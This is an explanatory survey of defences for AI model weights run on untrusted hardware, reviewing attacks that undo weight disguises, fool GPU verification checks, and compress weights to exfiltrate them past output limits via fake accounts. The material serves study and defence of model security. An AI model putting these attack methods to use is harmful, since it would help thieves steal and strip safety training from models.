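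In a design like TransLinkGuard, the mask hides how the TEE reorders the activations. The attacker controls the GPU, so they already know what goes into the TEE. Once the mask is cancelled, they can compare the TEE's inputs with its outputs to find the secret order, then use it to restore the weights exactly. This attacker chooses the inputs they send to the TEE instead of following the protocol, which makes them more active than the attacker Wang and Zhou assume.

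For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, recovering one layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, one layer took about 100 minutes. The restored 8-billion-weight model matched the original's score of 82.34% on school mathematics problems. It produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

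Saini and colleagues also tried two simple defences, but neither stopped the attack. The first was to mix each mask from a random selection of the stock, which forced the attacker to collect more samples. The second was to enlarge the stock, which made the attack take proportionally longer, but a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most 56 masks per layer for this model.

The attack by Saini and colleagues depends on masks being reused. They tested it on simulations of a system similar to TransLinkGuard that reuses a small stock of masks, whereas TransLinkGuard as published calls for a fresh mask each time. The attack would fail if the owner could keep supplying the device with fresh masks and their precomputed products. ArrowMatch and Collapse would still work, because they don't involve the masks.

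The test inputs that SOTER and TSQP use to check the GPU's answers have the same weakness, and here the reuse is part of the published design. SOTER builds all its tests from ten fixed inputs, so they lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and real activations almost never do. An attacker can find that space by collecting two separate batches of inputs, because it is the only thing the batches reliably share. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and return false results for all other inputs.

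Saini and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the activations followed a bell curve. Activations from a real model have more structure, which might make the tests harder to separate. Freivalds' check avoids the problem because its secret numbers never leave the TEE.

### What if there is no public checkpoint?

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio need a reference model whose columns they can match to the protected ones. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports a test on a protected GPT-2 in which the attacker used the wrong reference, a model with the same architecture that someone else had trained from scratch. Only 0.09% of the columns matched, and the copy's accuracy fell from 91.06% to 51.83%, about the same as guessing.

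The attacker can at least tell a good reference from a bad one by measuring, for each disguised column, how far the best match is ahead of the second best. The average gap was 0.805 for the correct checkpoint and 0.009 for the unrelated one. An attacker who isn't sure which public model a company started from could therefore try every model with the right dimensions and keep the one with the largest gap.

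Collapse needs the public checkpoint only in its final stage. Before that, the thief can line up the columns and remove the low-rank masks by comparing different versions of the disguised weights. This leaves the private columns in an unknown order and with unknown lengths, and any sparse mask is still in place. The public checkpoint then supplies the order and most of the lengths. Zhou and colleagues don't test whether a thief could get these some other way, perhaps from how neighbouring layers fit together.

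The attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't use a public checkpoint, so a developer that trained its model from scratch would be just as exposed to it as a company that fine-tuned a public one.

For such a developer, the lightweight disguises have been harder to break, but mainly because the attackers had no reference model to compare against. The reference may not have to be public. An intruder who had once copied an earlier version of the model could probably use it to match the columns of later versions fine-tuned from it. A published model from the same family might also work if the developer had trained both from the same starting weights.

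Companies that started from a public checkpoint are the most exposed to these attacks, but they also have the best alternative. In a design like TEESlice, the GPU holds no private weights, so an attacker has none to restore.

### Designs that nobody has broken yet

After breaking the four building blocks, Zhou and colleagues added two new ones. The first mixes columns, so that each disguised column combines two private ones. The second mixes rows as well, which means that the TEE also has to transform the activations before sending them to the GPU. The GPU holds

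M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂,

where L and S are the low-rank and sparse masks, and M₁ and M₂ are secret matrices made mostly of zeros, so the TEE can apply and undo them cheaply. In their prototype, one layer of BERT took 903 milliseconds with this scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak.

Across nine combinations of model and task, the stolen copies were on average as accurate as black-box copies, so Collapse got nothing useful from the disguised weights overall. But individual results varied widely. The copy of ViT did much worse than a black-box copy, while the copy of the smaller Qwen model reached 66.94% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 51.17% for a black-box copy. The disguised weights may still have leaked some information in that case.

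Zhou and colleagues tested their new scheme against the unmodified Collapse attack, which they had designed the scheme to stop. They don't claim general security, and they leave adapted attacks to future work. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but failed when somebody looked for a different pattern. In the new scheme, each disguised column still contains only two private columns, which leaves a fair amount of structure for an adapted attack to exploit.

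GroupCover mixes more columns at a time by sorting them into groups and multiplying each group by a secret matrix. This changes the columns' directions, but the TEE's work still grows with the square of the matrix's width, as it does in ordinary multiplication. Zhou and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that a thief could use the public checkpoint to guess the groups, because GroupCover groups columns by how close they are to each other and fine-tuned columns stay close to the public ones.

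Amulet, the system by Mao and colleagues, goes further by multiplying each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices. If those matrices can be any invertible ones, a single disguised matrix could have come from any invertible weight matrix of the same size, so comparing it with a public checkpoint wouldn't help. But an attacker has more to study than single matrices, because the layers have to work together and the GPU has to apply the non-linear steps to disguised numbers. The published experiments with ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse don't include Amulet, and neither do those of Saini and colleagues, so its resistance to these attacks is untested.

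## Does any split come with a proof of security?

Microsoft researchers have proved a security result for a design called SLIP, in which the customer's device runs the exposed part of the model and the protected core can run in a TEE or on the company's own cloud server. The proof covers only the messages that pass between the two parts. The claim that a thief can do little with the exposed weights rests on experiments. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the design, and *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definitions and proofs.

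### How SLIP divides a weight matrix

SLIP uses singular value decomposition, the technique that ArrowRevelio uses to find the strongest pattern in a disguised matrix. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each uⱼ is a column of numbers and each vⱼᵀ is a row. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular value σⱼ measures how strong the pattern is, and the strongest comes first. SLIP hides H, the sum of the k strongest patterns, in the protected core and exposes E, the sum of the rest, so W = H + E.

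Take the matrix W with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). It has two patterns, with strengths 10 and 2:

- H has the rows (5, 5) and (5, 5).
- E has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For the input x = (3, 5), the full matrix gives (38, 42). The exposed matrix alone gives (−2, 2), which is nowhere near.

Refael and colleagues found that the singular values of important layers in several popular models decay roughly exponentially, so a few patterns account for much of what a matrix does. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with k = 50, the core can store H as two thin matrices and apply it with 409,600 multiplications, about 2.4% of the 16.8 million that W needs. SLIP splits only the layers it treats as critical and puts the others whole on the device.

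The core has to hide more than one pattern, because a thief can work out a single pattern like the one in the example. Both rows of E are multiples of (1, −1), and the only direction perpendicular to that is (1, 1), so H must be some number c times a matrix of ones. If the thief learns that (3, 5) gives (38, 42), then 8c − 2 = 38, and c is 5. Refael and colleagues show that this works for a matrix of any size when k is 1.

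### Passing activations between the two sides

If the core sent its activations to the device unmasked, an attacker could collect enough inputs and outputs to solve for H. SLIP therefore masks them much as Slalom does:

1. In advance, the core picks a random mask r, here (10, 2), and computes rE = (8, −8).
2. When the activations x = (3, 5) arrive, the core computes its own share, xH = (40, 40), and sends x + r = (13, 7) to the device.
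3. The device multiplies by E and returns (6, −6).
4. The core subtracts (8, −8) to get (−2, 2) and adds (40, 40), which makes (38, 42). It then applies the non-linear function and masks the result for the next layer.

Like Slalom, the real protocol works modulo a large prime.

### What SLIP-SEC proves

Jain and colleagues define security using a simulator, as is common in cryptography. During a run, the attacker sees the exposed weights, the masked activations and the model's final answer. The simulator is a program that receives only the input, the final answer and the exposed weights, and generates a fake record of the whole exchange. The protocol is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish the fake record from the real one. The attacker could then have produced an equally good record from the simulator's three inputs alone, so they learned nothing more about the hidden weights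 from the exchange.

The simulator for SLIP writes random numbers where the masked activations would be. Since each mask is uniformly random, the real masked activations have exactly the same distribution as these numbers, so the proof doesn't need to assume that any problem is hard to solve. As with Slalom, the security of a working system would depend on its random number generator.

The theorem has several conditions. The attacker must be "honest but curious", which means they follow the protocol but study everything they receive. The model must be a plain stack of matrices and non-linear functions, and the protocol must split every matrix. Jain and colleagues write that the protocol suits any layer that applies a matrix and then a non-linear function. The attention step doesn't have that form because it multiplies activations by activations. Refael and colleagues give a separate procedure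 for this step, but the SLIP-SEC theorem doesn't cover that procedure.

The core also needs a new mask for every layer each time the model runs, and Refael and colleagues acknowledge that preparing these masks takes a lot of computation.

For a device that returns wrong results, Jain and colleagues add Freivalds' check. If the model has L split layers, the prime is p and the core makes c independent checks per layer, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer is at most

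L / pᶜ.

The check also helps to keep the weights secret. Without it, an attacker could alter the activations in the middle of the model and see how the final answer changed, which an ordinary customer can't do. If the check detects a change, the core stops before giving an answer. Jain and colleagues give a shorter argument for a cheating device than for an honest one. They point out that the messages to a cheating device still look random, but they don't construct a simulator for it.

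The theorem does not cover a model with only some of its layers split, which is the kind Refael and colleagues tested. When a split layer is followed by one that runs entirely on the device, the core has to send that layer's input unmasked. The device then supplies the input to the next split layer. An attacker who controls the device could therefore choose what goes into a group of protected layers and read what comes out. If the group is a single matrix, this may be enough to solve for it. If the group is larger, the attacker can train a replacement on thousands of numbers per token, as in the setting Huang and colleagues studied.

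### Is the exposed part really of little use?

The theorem would still hold if the core kept nothing and the device held the whole model, because the simulator is given the exposed weights. To conclude that SLIP prevents theft, we must also assume that the split is "safe". Jain and colleagues call a split safe if, for every efficient attacker who has the exposed weights and can query the model, there is another who can only query it and makes about as good a copy. Neither paper proves that any split of a real model is safe. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every language model has a safe split.

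They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, using text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In all three models, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain matrices in a single transformer layer raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands. The most sensitive type of matrix differed between models, so they recommend splitting every matrix in a chosen layer. When they skipped one to seven layers at a time, the early layers mattered most, and the last few mattered too.

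This shows that the exposed part is useless as it stands, but a badly broken model may still be easy to repair. TransLinkGuard's shuffled weights were also useless until somebody put them back in order. Refael and colleagues therefore tried to restore Phi-2 by fine-tuning the exposed part with LoRA on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They compared five splits with a model that had random starting weights. All five exposed models performed at chance level before fine-tuning. The splits that kept 2.5% to 8% of the model in the core and put the rest on the device resisted repair. When the core held less, the attacker restored more of the model's performance.

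The attacker in this test was weaker than the one in the definition of a safe split, because they trained on public data, never queried the protected model, and ignored what the exposed matrices reveal about the hidden ones. The reasoning that breaks SLIP when k is 1 still helps a thief when k is larger. Suppose the core hides 50 patterns of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The thief can find the 50-dimensional space of inputs that E turns into zero and the 50-dimensional space of outputs that E never produces. H works in exactly these two spaces, so the thief is missing only the 50 × 50 table that connects them.

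That table has 2,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. A thief could try to learn only those numbers from the model's answers, which would probably take far fewer queries than fine-tuning without this knowledge. Rounding the exposed weights would make the two spaces slightly less exact, and matrices that aren't square leave more to learn. Refael and colleagues note that the exposed patterns constrain the hidden ones, but conclude that hiding two or more leaves enough unknown. Neither paper tests this kind of attack.

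SLIP's exposed weights are more likely to be safe if the company trained its model from scratch than if it fine-tuned a public checkpoint. The exposed matrix is the private matrix minus a low-rank one, so it has the same form as a matrix under a low-rank mask, with no shuffling or scaling to undo. If the model was fine-tuned, a thief can replace the missing part with the corresponding part of the public weights. This attack worked well on BERT even when the mask covered a twelfth of the dimensions. SLIP's 50 patterns cover a smaller share of 4,096 dimensions, but they are the strongest ones, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on SLIP.

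### The estimate of SLIP's speed

Refael and colleagues calculated SLIP's delay but did not measure it. They treated Llama 2 as a stack of 224 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, and split 70 of them between a small device and a cloud server with k = 50. For an input of 32 tokens, they calculated a delay of 222 milliseconds: 150 for the device, 71 for the network and less than one for the server. The server would do 1.5% of the operations.

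The paper's estimate of network time is much too low under its own assumptions. The two sides make 141 transfers of 131,072 numbers each, or about 18.5 million in total, but the paper lists 1.848 million. At four bytes per number and 25 megabytes a second, the data alone would take about three seconds. The paper also counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once. Counting it for every transfer adds nearly five seconds, for a total of about eight. A TEE inside the device would avoid most of this time because the data would never cross a network.

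The 1.5% doesn't include the computation needed for fresh masks either. The estimate seems to assume that the server mixes each mask from 50 noise vectors, and Saini and colleagues broke masks made from a small reused stock. To meet the conditions of the proof, the trusted side would have to compute rE in advance for all 70 split matrices, which is about 31% of the model's multiplications.

### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

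Some cryptographic methods leave no readable weights on the untrusted machine, so the owner doesn't have to guess which part of the model matters. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the result. With multi-party computation, several computers work on shares of a secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the simplest kind of sharing, in which the shares add up to the secret. Modulo 101, for instance, a weight of 7 could be stored as 58 on one computer and 50 on another, and each share alone is a random number.

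Most recent systems use these methods to hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, rather than to protect the model from theft. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) encrypt the prompt but state that they don't protect the weights, which remain readable on the server. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) divide the user's input between two servers and treat the weights as public by default, although their method also works when the weights are split into shares.

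Some designs save time by letting the user's computer decrypt intermediate results and do part of the computation. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes one such design and warns that a determined user could recover the weights of each segment using ordinary regression.

The table gives some recent overhead figures. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects those in the last row from earlier systems and contrasts them with an overhead of less than 7% for TEEs.

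| Method | Task | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128-token input | 366.4 seconds on an Nvidia H100 | Fan and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption with the user's help | Genomic model, one example | 1.86 hours on an A100-class GPU | *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* |
| Two-server computation | GPT-2, 128-token input | 1.07 seconds, 0.78 GB exchanged, 11.9 GB of single-use keys | Ma and colleagues |
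| Two-server computation | GPT-Neo, 128-token input | 5.12 seconds, 3.9 GB exchanged, 65.7 GB of single-use keys | Ma and colleagues |
| Multi-party computation, earlier systems | LLaMA, 7 billion weights, one token | About 5 to 8 minutes | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |

An older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, so the Llama 3 result is a large improvement. It is also only about twice TransLinkGuard's time with fresh masks for a model and prompt of the same size, although the two ran on different hardware and TransLinkGuard could prepare its masks in advance.

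Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation. The activations would then be encrypted from the first layer on, so every later layer would have to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes this as requiring substantially more computation than other operations on encrypted data. Fan and colleagues' timings of the older method give some idea of the difference. Only the attention step in that method multiplied two encrypted matrices. By a rough count, this step accounts for about 0.5% of the multiplications in a layer's matrix products, but it took 15% of the time spent on those products.

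Multi-party computation is faster in the table, but it requires at least two computers that the thief doesn't control together. Anyone who gets both shares can add them to recover the model. If the bank ran one server, the company would have to run the other, which would do about as much work as the bank's, so the company would save little by moving the model to the bank. Distance also slows the computation. Ma and colleagues estimated that BERT-large, which took 3 seconds on two GPUs in their tests, would take 23 seconds over a wide-area network.

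In principle, the company could avoid the second computer with cryptographic obfuscation, which turns a program into one that gives the same outputs but hides how it computes them. The bank could then run the whole model alone. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. The obfuscated function took 23.5 minutes to prepare, 11.6 gigabytes to store and 77 seconds to run.

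### What these proofs leave out

None of these methods stops a thief from using a model's answers to copy it. The simulator in SLIP-SEC receives the model's answer, so the definition of security allows the attacker to learn whatever the answers reveal. Refael and colleagues cite work by Canales-Martínez, Shamir and others showing how to reconstruct certain kinds of network from queries alone, and they know of no rigorous defence against this, only makeshift ones such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers.

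The proofs also assume that an attacker can't see into or tamper with the trusted side. Jain and colleagues leave out side channels and weak random numbers, and either could undo the protection. If an attacker could predict the masks, they could subtract them and solve for the hidden weights. Even without predicting the masks, a device's owner who could return the TEE to an earlier saved state might get it to use the same masks twice, which would expose the differences between activations.

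Side channels can reveal weights even when the masks are perfect. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on neural networks inside an SGX enclave. In common machine-learning libraries, which memory an activation function (the non-linear step) accesses depends on its input. An attacker who controls the operating system can watch these accesses and recover weights without opening the machine or seeing the model's answers. SLIP's core runs activation functions for every layer it protects, so it would need code whose memory accesses don't depend on the data.

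An attacker with physical access can also measure how much power a chip draws. *Guess My Weight* (2026) used 1,000 such measurements to recover all 32 bits of one weight in a small network. The paper did not test a TEE, and recovering one weight is far from recovering a whole model. But SLIP concentrates the most valuable weights in a small core, and the device's owner can keep measuring indefinitely.

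## How far does splitting limit the damage of one breach?

Splitting a model limits the damage from a breach if the thief gets only one of its parts and can do little with it. Some splits meet only one of these conditions. In TEESlice, for example, copying the GPU's memory reveals nothing private, but a thief who breaks into the protected core gets the whole model, because the rest is free to download.

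### What each part is worth to a thief

| Design | What the exposed part gives a thief | What the core gives a thief | What the owner can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hidden layers (DarkneTZ) | Most of the private model | The private versions of a few layers | Nothing, since the stolen weights keep their value |
| Public base, private adapters (TEESlice) | A model that anyone can download | The whole private model | Nothing, since an old adapter still works with the public base |
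| Disguised weights (TransLinkGuard) | Nothing that runs, until the thief undoes the disguise | Keys to any weights disguised with them | The keys and the disguised weights |
| Strongest patterns hidden (SLIP) | A badly broken model | The strongest patterns of some matrices, of unknown value alone | Nothing, unless the owner retrains the model, because the split has no key |

A thief who has only the exposed part can take as long as they like to rebuild the rest, by retraining or by querying the protected model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, measure the value of a partial theft with the ratio

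compute needed to finish the copy ÷ compute needed to train the model from scratch.

If the ratio is 0.6, the theft saves the thief 40% of the cost of training. Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would very likely make the copy too expensive for a small group, since training a large model costs so much. A government could still afford it. The ratio can also be far below 0.1, as the thefts from Serdab and similar splits showed.

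Even an incomplete copy of a very capable model might be dangerous. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

Taking only the core is harder, because the thief has to break a TEE or get into a well-guarded server. The thief's gain depends on the design. Keys are useless without the weights they unlock. Two hidden layers out of 80 are probably not much use either, although a thief could try putting them into a public checkpoint of the same model. But if the core is an adapter, the thief gets the entire secret.

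If the thief gets both parts, they can run, alter or sell the model without any TEE. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that they can also remove its safety training. The owner can't recall the stolen copy, and can only release better models to reduce its value or try to find out where it came from.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark for tracing stolen copies. The watermark slightly changes the weights of one layer to encode a 128-bit message, which can record when and where the owner made that copy. Adding it took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, and Brown and colleagues could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

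### Copying the model by queries

Splitting the model doesn't stop a thief from training a surrogate on its answers, because the thief needs neither part. Changing the keys doesn't help either, because the surrogate has its own weights.

Queries can sometimes reveal a model's actual weights too. Besides the attacks on language models' final layers, Brown and colleagues cite one that extracted an entire logistic classifier, a very simple kind of model. Copies of a model's abilities usually fall well short of the original, though having the exposed part helps an attacker a great deal.

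RAND recommends separate defences against copying a model by querying it. From the third of its five security levels upwards, the developer limits how many queries each account can make and looks for suspicious patterns, both in each user's history and across all users, since a thief may have many fake accounts. At the fourth level, the developer also makes small random changes to the answers. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of its others.

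A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of this. On the bank's computer, only the protected core can be trusted to count queries. If the bank could restore the TEE to an earlier saved state, it could reset the count.

### When does a new key make a stolen copy useless?

Suppose the owner disguises a weight of 6 by multiplying it by a secret key, 2, and a thief copies the result, 12. The owner then destroys the old key, chooses 5 as the new one, and puts 30 on the GPU. If the thief later breaks into the core and finds the new key, they can't use it to recover the weight from the old copy, because 12 ÷ 5 is 2.4. But if they can also read the 30 on the GPU, they can divide it by 5 and get 6.

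A new key therefore helps against an intruder who copies the exposed part, loses access, and gets into the core only later. This works only if the owner has destroyed every copy of the old key, including backups. RAND's highest security level similarly requires that lost keys be unrecoverable, even if that means losing the data. The disguise must also protect the exposed part from a thief without the key, which lightweight disguises have failed to do when the thief had a public checkpoint.

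Changing the key doesn't help much against the bank's administrator, who can copy each new version as it arrives and wait for a chance to break the TEE. With the lightweight disguises, changing keys can even help the administrator, because Zhou and colleagues' attack works by comparing versions.

### Why the parts need separate machines

Anyone who controls the bank's computer can read the exposed part of the model. Physical attacks on a TEE, and many software attacks, start from that same control, so a thief who gets the core this way can get the exposed part too. The owner then loses as much as if the whole model had been inside the TEE.

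To contain a breach, the owner has to put the parts on separate machines. Ideally, a different person or organisation controls each machine and has no access to the other. SLIP allows this because its core can run on the company's server while the exposed part runs at the bank.

Suppose each of two custodians has a 0.05 probability of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the probability that both happen is

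0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. A single custodian with the whole model would lose it with probability 0.05, or one in 20. But two custodians also give thieves two targets. The probability that at least one of them suffers a breach is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the owner is almost twice as likely to lose something.

Real breaches are rarely independent. Both custodians might use the same kind of TEE, the same operating system or the same outside contractor. Suppose there is also a 0.01 probability that a shared flaw exposes both parts at once. The probability of losing both becomes

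0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125,

which is five times as high as before. Most of the remaining risk now comes from the shared flaw. Adding a third custodian with the same flaw would lower the figure only to about 0.0101, so the owner would do better to give the two custodians different hardware and software.

This calculation assumes that neither part is much use without the other. If the exposed part is a public model, a thief only needs to steal the core, so the owner's risk stays at 0.05, the same as the core custodian's, wherever the rest of the model runs.

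Separate custodians also make everyday work harder. Thiergart argues that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they adopted the strict compartmentalisation of information common in US government programmes. Dividing a model between teams would presumably have some of the same drawbacks.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

In the setting Long and colleagues consider, participants who don't trust each other pool their computers to train and run a model, and share the income. This works only if no participant can leave with a full copy. Each computer holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and several computers hold copies of the same stage. A thief could eventually collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

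To prevent this, neighbouring stages keep changing their weights together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. At each change, the first stage multiplies its weight by a random number and the second divides its weight by the same number. If the number is 2, the weights become 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. If the next number is 5, they become 60 and 0.5. A thief who combines the 12 from before the second change with the 0.5 from after it gets 6 instead of 30.

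In the real system, a random invertible matrix T, usually a rotation, takes the place of the random number. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, they become VT and T⁻¹U, and their product is still VU. The participants discard each T after using it. A participant knows the change made during its own time step and could use it to connect pieces from two neighbouring steps, so newcomers must wait two steps before joining.

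Long and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity shifted by less than 0.01 after 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days at one change every 30 seconds. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless each computer kept a more precise copy of its weights on disk.

The system added about 3% to Llama's delay, 0.1% to its network traffic and 10% to its GPU memory when it made one change every 30 seconds. A single change takes 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of that interval, so the 3% presumably covers changes at the boundaries of all 16 layers. Long and colleagues simulated everything on one machine, so a real network of volunteers might be slower.

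They also tried to repair a Llama model whose layers all came from different times. At first it was no better than a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%. This test had a mismatch at every layer, so a model with only a few large stages might be much easier to repair.

A thief might not need to retrain. If they saw the activations for the same text at two different times, they could solve for the matrix that connects the two versions. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends inputs to different copies of the stages at random, and the same input is very unlikely to come up twice. But a thief who was also a customer could presumably submit the same text repeatedly until it reached their computers at both times.

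The chance of collecting a full set of matching stages depends on the share p of the computers that the thief controls, the number of copies R of each stage, the number of stages S, and the number of time steps T. Without the changes, it is roughly (pRT)^S, so it keeps growing until the thief is almost certain to succeed. With them, it is roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S,

because the thief has to get every stage within three consecutive steps. (Both formulas hold only while the result is small.)

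Suppose a thief controls 1% of the computers, each stage has ten copies, and the system runs for a year, which is about a million steps. With 30 stages, the thief's chance of success is about three in a trillion. With ten stages, it is 78%, using the exact version of the formula. Both figures assume the system reassigns computers at every step. Long and colleagues recommend keeping them in place, which would make the theft harder.

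The changes offer no protection against participants who collude and hold a copy of every stage at the same time, because those copies already fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers. An honest majority wouldn't be enough. If colluders owned 30% of the computers in the 30-stage example, they would have a 97% chance of holding at least one of the ten copies of any given stage, and a 42% chance of holding all 30 stages at once.

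If the system works, nobody, not even the people who started the project, can inspect the full weights or withdraw the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this could help people run harmful services.

Changing the weights in this way protects less when one server holds both sides of the change. Brown and colleagues tested a version in which a server keeps changing two matrices in each attention step, so that fragments stolen on different days don't match. The product of the two matrices never changes, just as 12 × 2.5 and 60 × 0.5 both equal 30. A thief who copies both matrices on the same day can compute that product and use it to convert the weights to a standard form.

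Brown and colleagues recovered one layer of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and had it working inside a smaller model after a few dozen training steps. Recovering all the layers together was much harder. In Long and colleagues' system, the two sides of each change at a stage boundary belong to different participants, so a thief with one stage can't compute the product.

### Sharing stored weights

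A model that isn't running can have stronger protection. Its owner can divide it into shares like those in multi-party computation, a method called secret sharing. In the version that Adi Shamir described in 1979, some of the shares are enough to recover the secret. To share a weight of 7 among three custodians, working modulo 101, the owner might choose the random number 20 and hand out

7 + 20 = 27, 7 + 2 × 20 = 47 and 7 + 3 × 20 = 67.

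The three shares lie on a straight line that starts at the weight, 7. Any two custodians can work out the line and recover the weight. One custodian alone can't, because a line through their share could start at any possible weight.

The owner can also reissue these shares safely. If the new random number is 33, the shares become 40, 73 and 5. An old share and a new one lie on different lines, so together they still reveal nothing, and a thief has to get two shares from the same issue.

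Each share is as large as the original, so three custodians of a 140-gigabyte model would store 420 gigabytes in total. Encrypting the weights in the ordinary way and splitting only the key into shares takes much less storage, because the key can be as short as 32 bytes.

Secret sharing protects only the stored model. Before the model can run, someone has to reassemble the weights or the key on one machine, and a breach of that machine would be enough to steal the model. The custodians could avoid this by computing on the shares with multi-party computation, but Long and colleagues reject cryptographic methods because they add too much overhead at their intended scale. In their own system, the participants can run the model without ever assembling it, but each can read the weights of its own stage. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to backups and to models in transit.

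### Recommendations for developers' own data centres

Under RAND's benchmarks, AI developers gather the weights in a few well-guarded places instead of dividing them. Each of the five levels describes the security that would probably stop a particular kind of attacker, starting with amateurs at SL1.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted copies on a limited number of monitored servers |
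| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; several people must approve any full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated servers; hardware limits on output; TEEs |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

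None of RAND's security levels involves dividing a model's weights between custodians. The devices in SL5 would have to keep the weights themselves, not just their keys, inside the TEE, which would rule out most of the splits in this field. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

RAND applies the reasoning behind separate custodians to the defences around the weights. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. The security team has to expect each layer to hold even if all the others fail, and tests each one separately. RAND adds layers at the higher levels because a state may know many flaws that the software's makers haven't found. An attacker who gets through all the layers still finds the complete model.

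*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), does recommend dividing up secrets, but these are research ideas rather than model weights. Research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't lock them all in one place and has to limit how much each person knows. Weights are easier to centralise on secured servers.

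*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) expands RAND's highest security level into a more detailed standard. Its first version has 43 controls and focuses on the buildings, hardware and staff that companies need to plan for years in advance. The *Security Architecture* section describes "weight enclaves", which isolate the systems that need direct access to the weights from the rest of a secure network. These enclaves separate groups of machines rather than parts of a model.

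Developers had a long way to go in May 2025, when Thiergart estimated in a talk that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

### How compression speeds up theft

Output limits work because weights are so large. One of RAND's example limits for SL4 allows no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave the protected servers each year, so a full copy would take at least 20 years to get out. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first.

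Brown and colleagues realised that, unlike people who compress a model for normal use, a thief doesn't need it to run well straight away, because they can repair it by retraining it after the theft. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list, then does the same with the remaining errors.

Brown and colleagues compressed the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2 from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, but it is nearly 14-fold by these figures. After retraining on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing.

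The researchers also suggest that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights might compress 160-fold. They estimated this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, because they didn't run full tests of the model's performance.

To estimate the effect on a theft, they imagine an intruder who has already broken into the servers of a model with 1.8 trillion weights. The intruder hides the weights in the answers to 200,000 fake accounts, using a tenth of the output, and has a 0.1% chance of being caught each day. Their formula gives these results:

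| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

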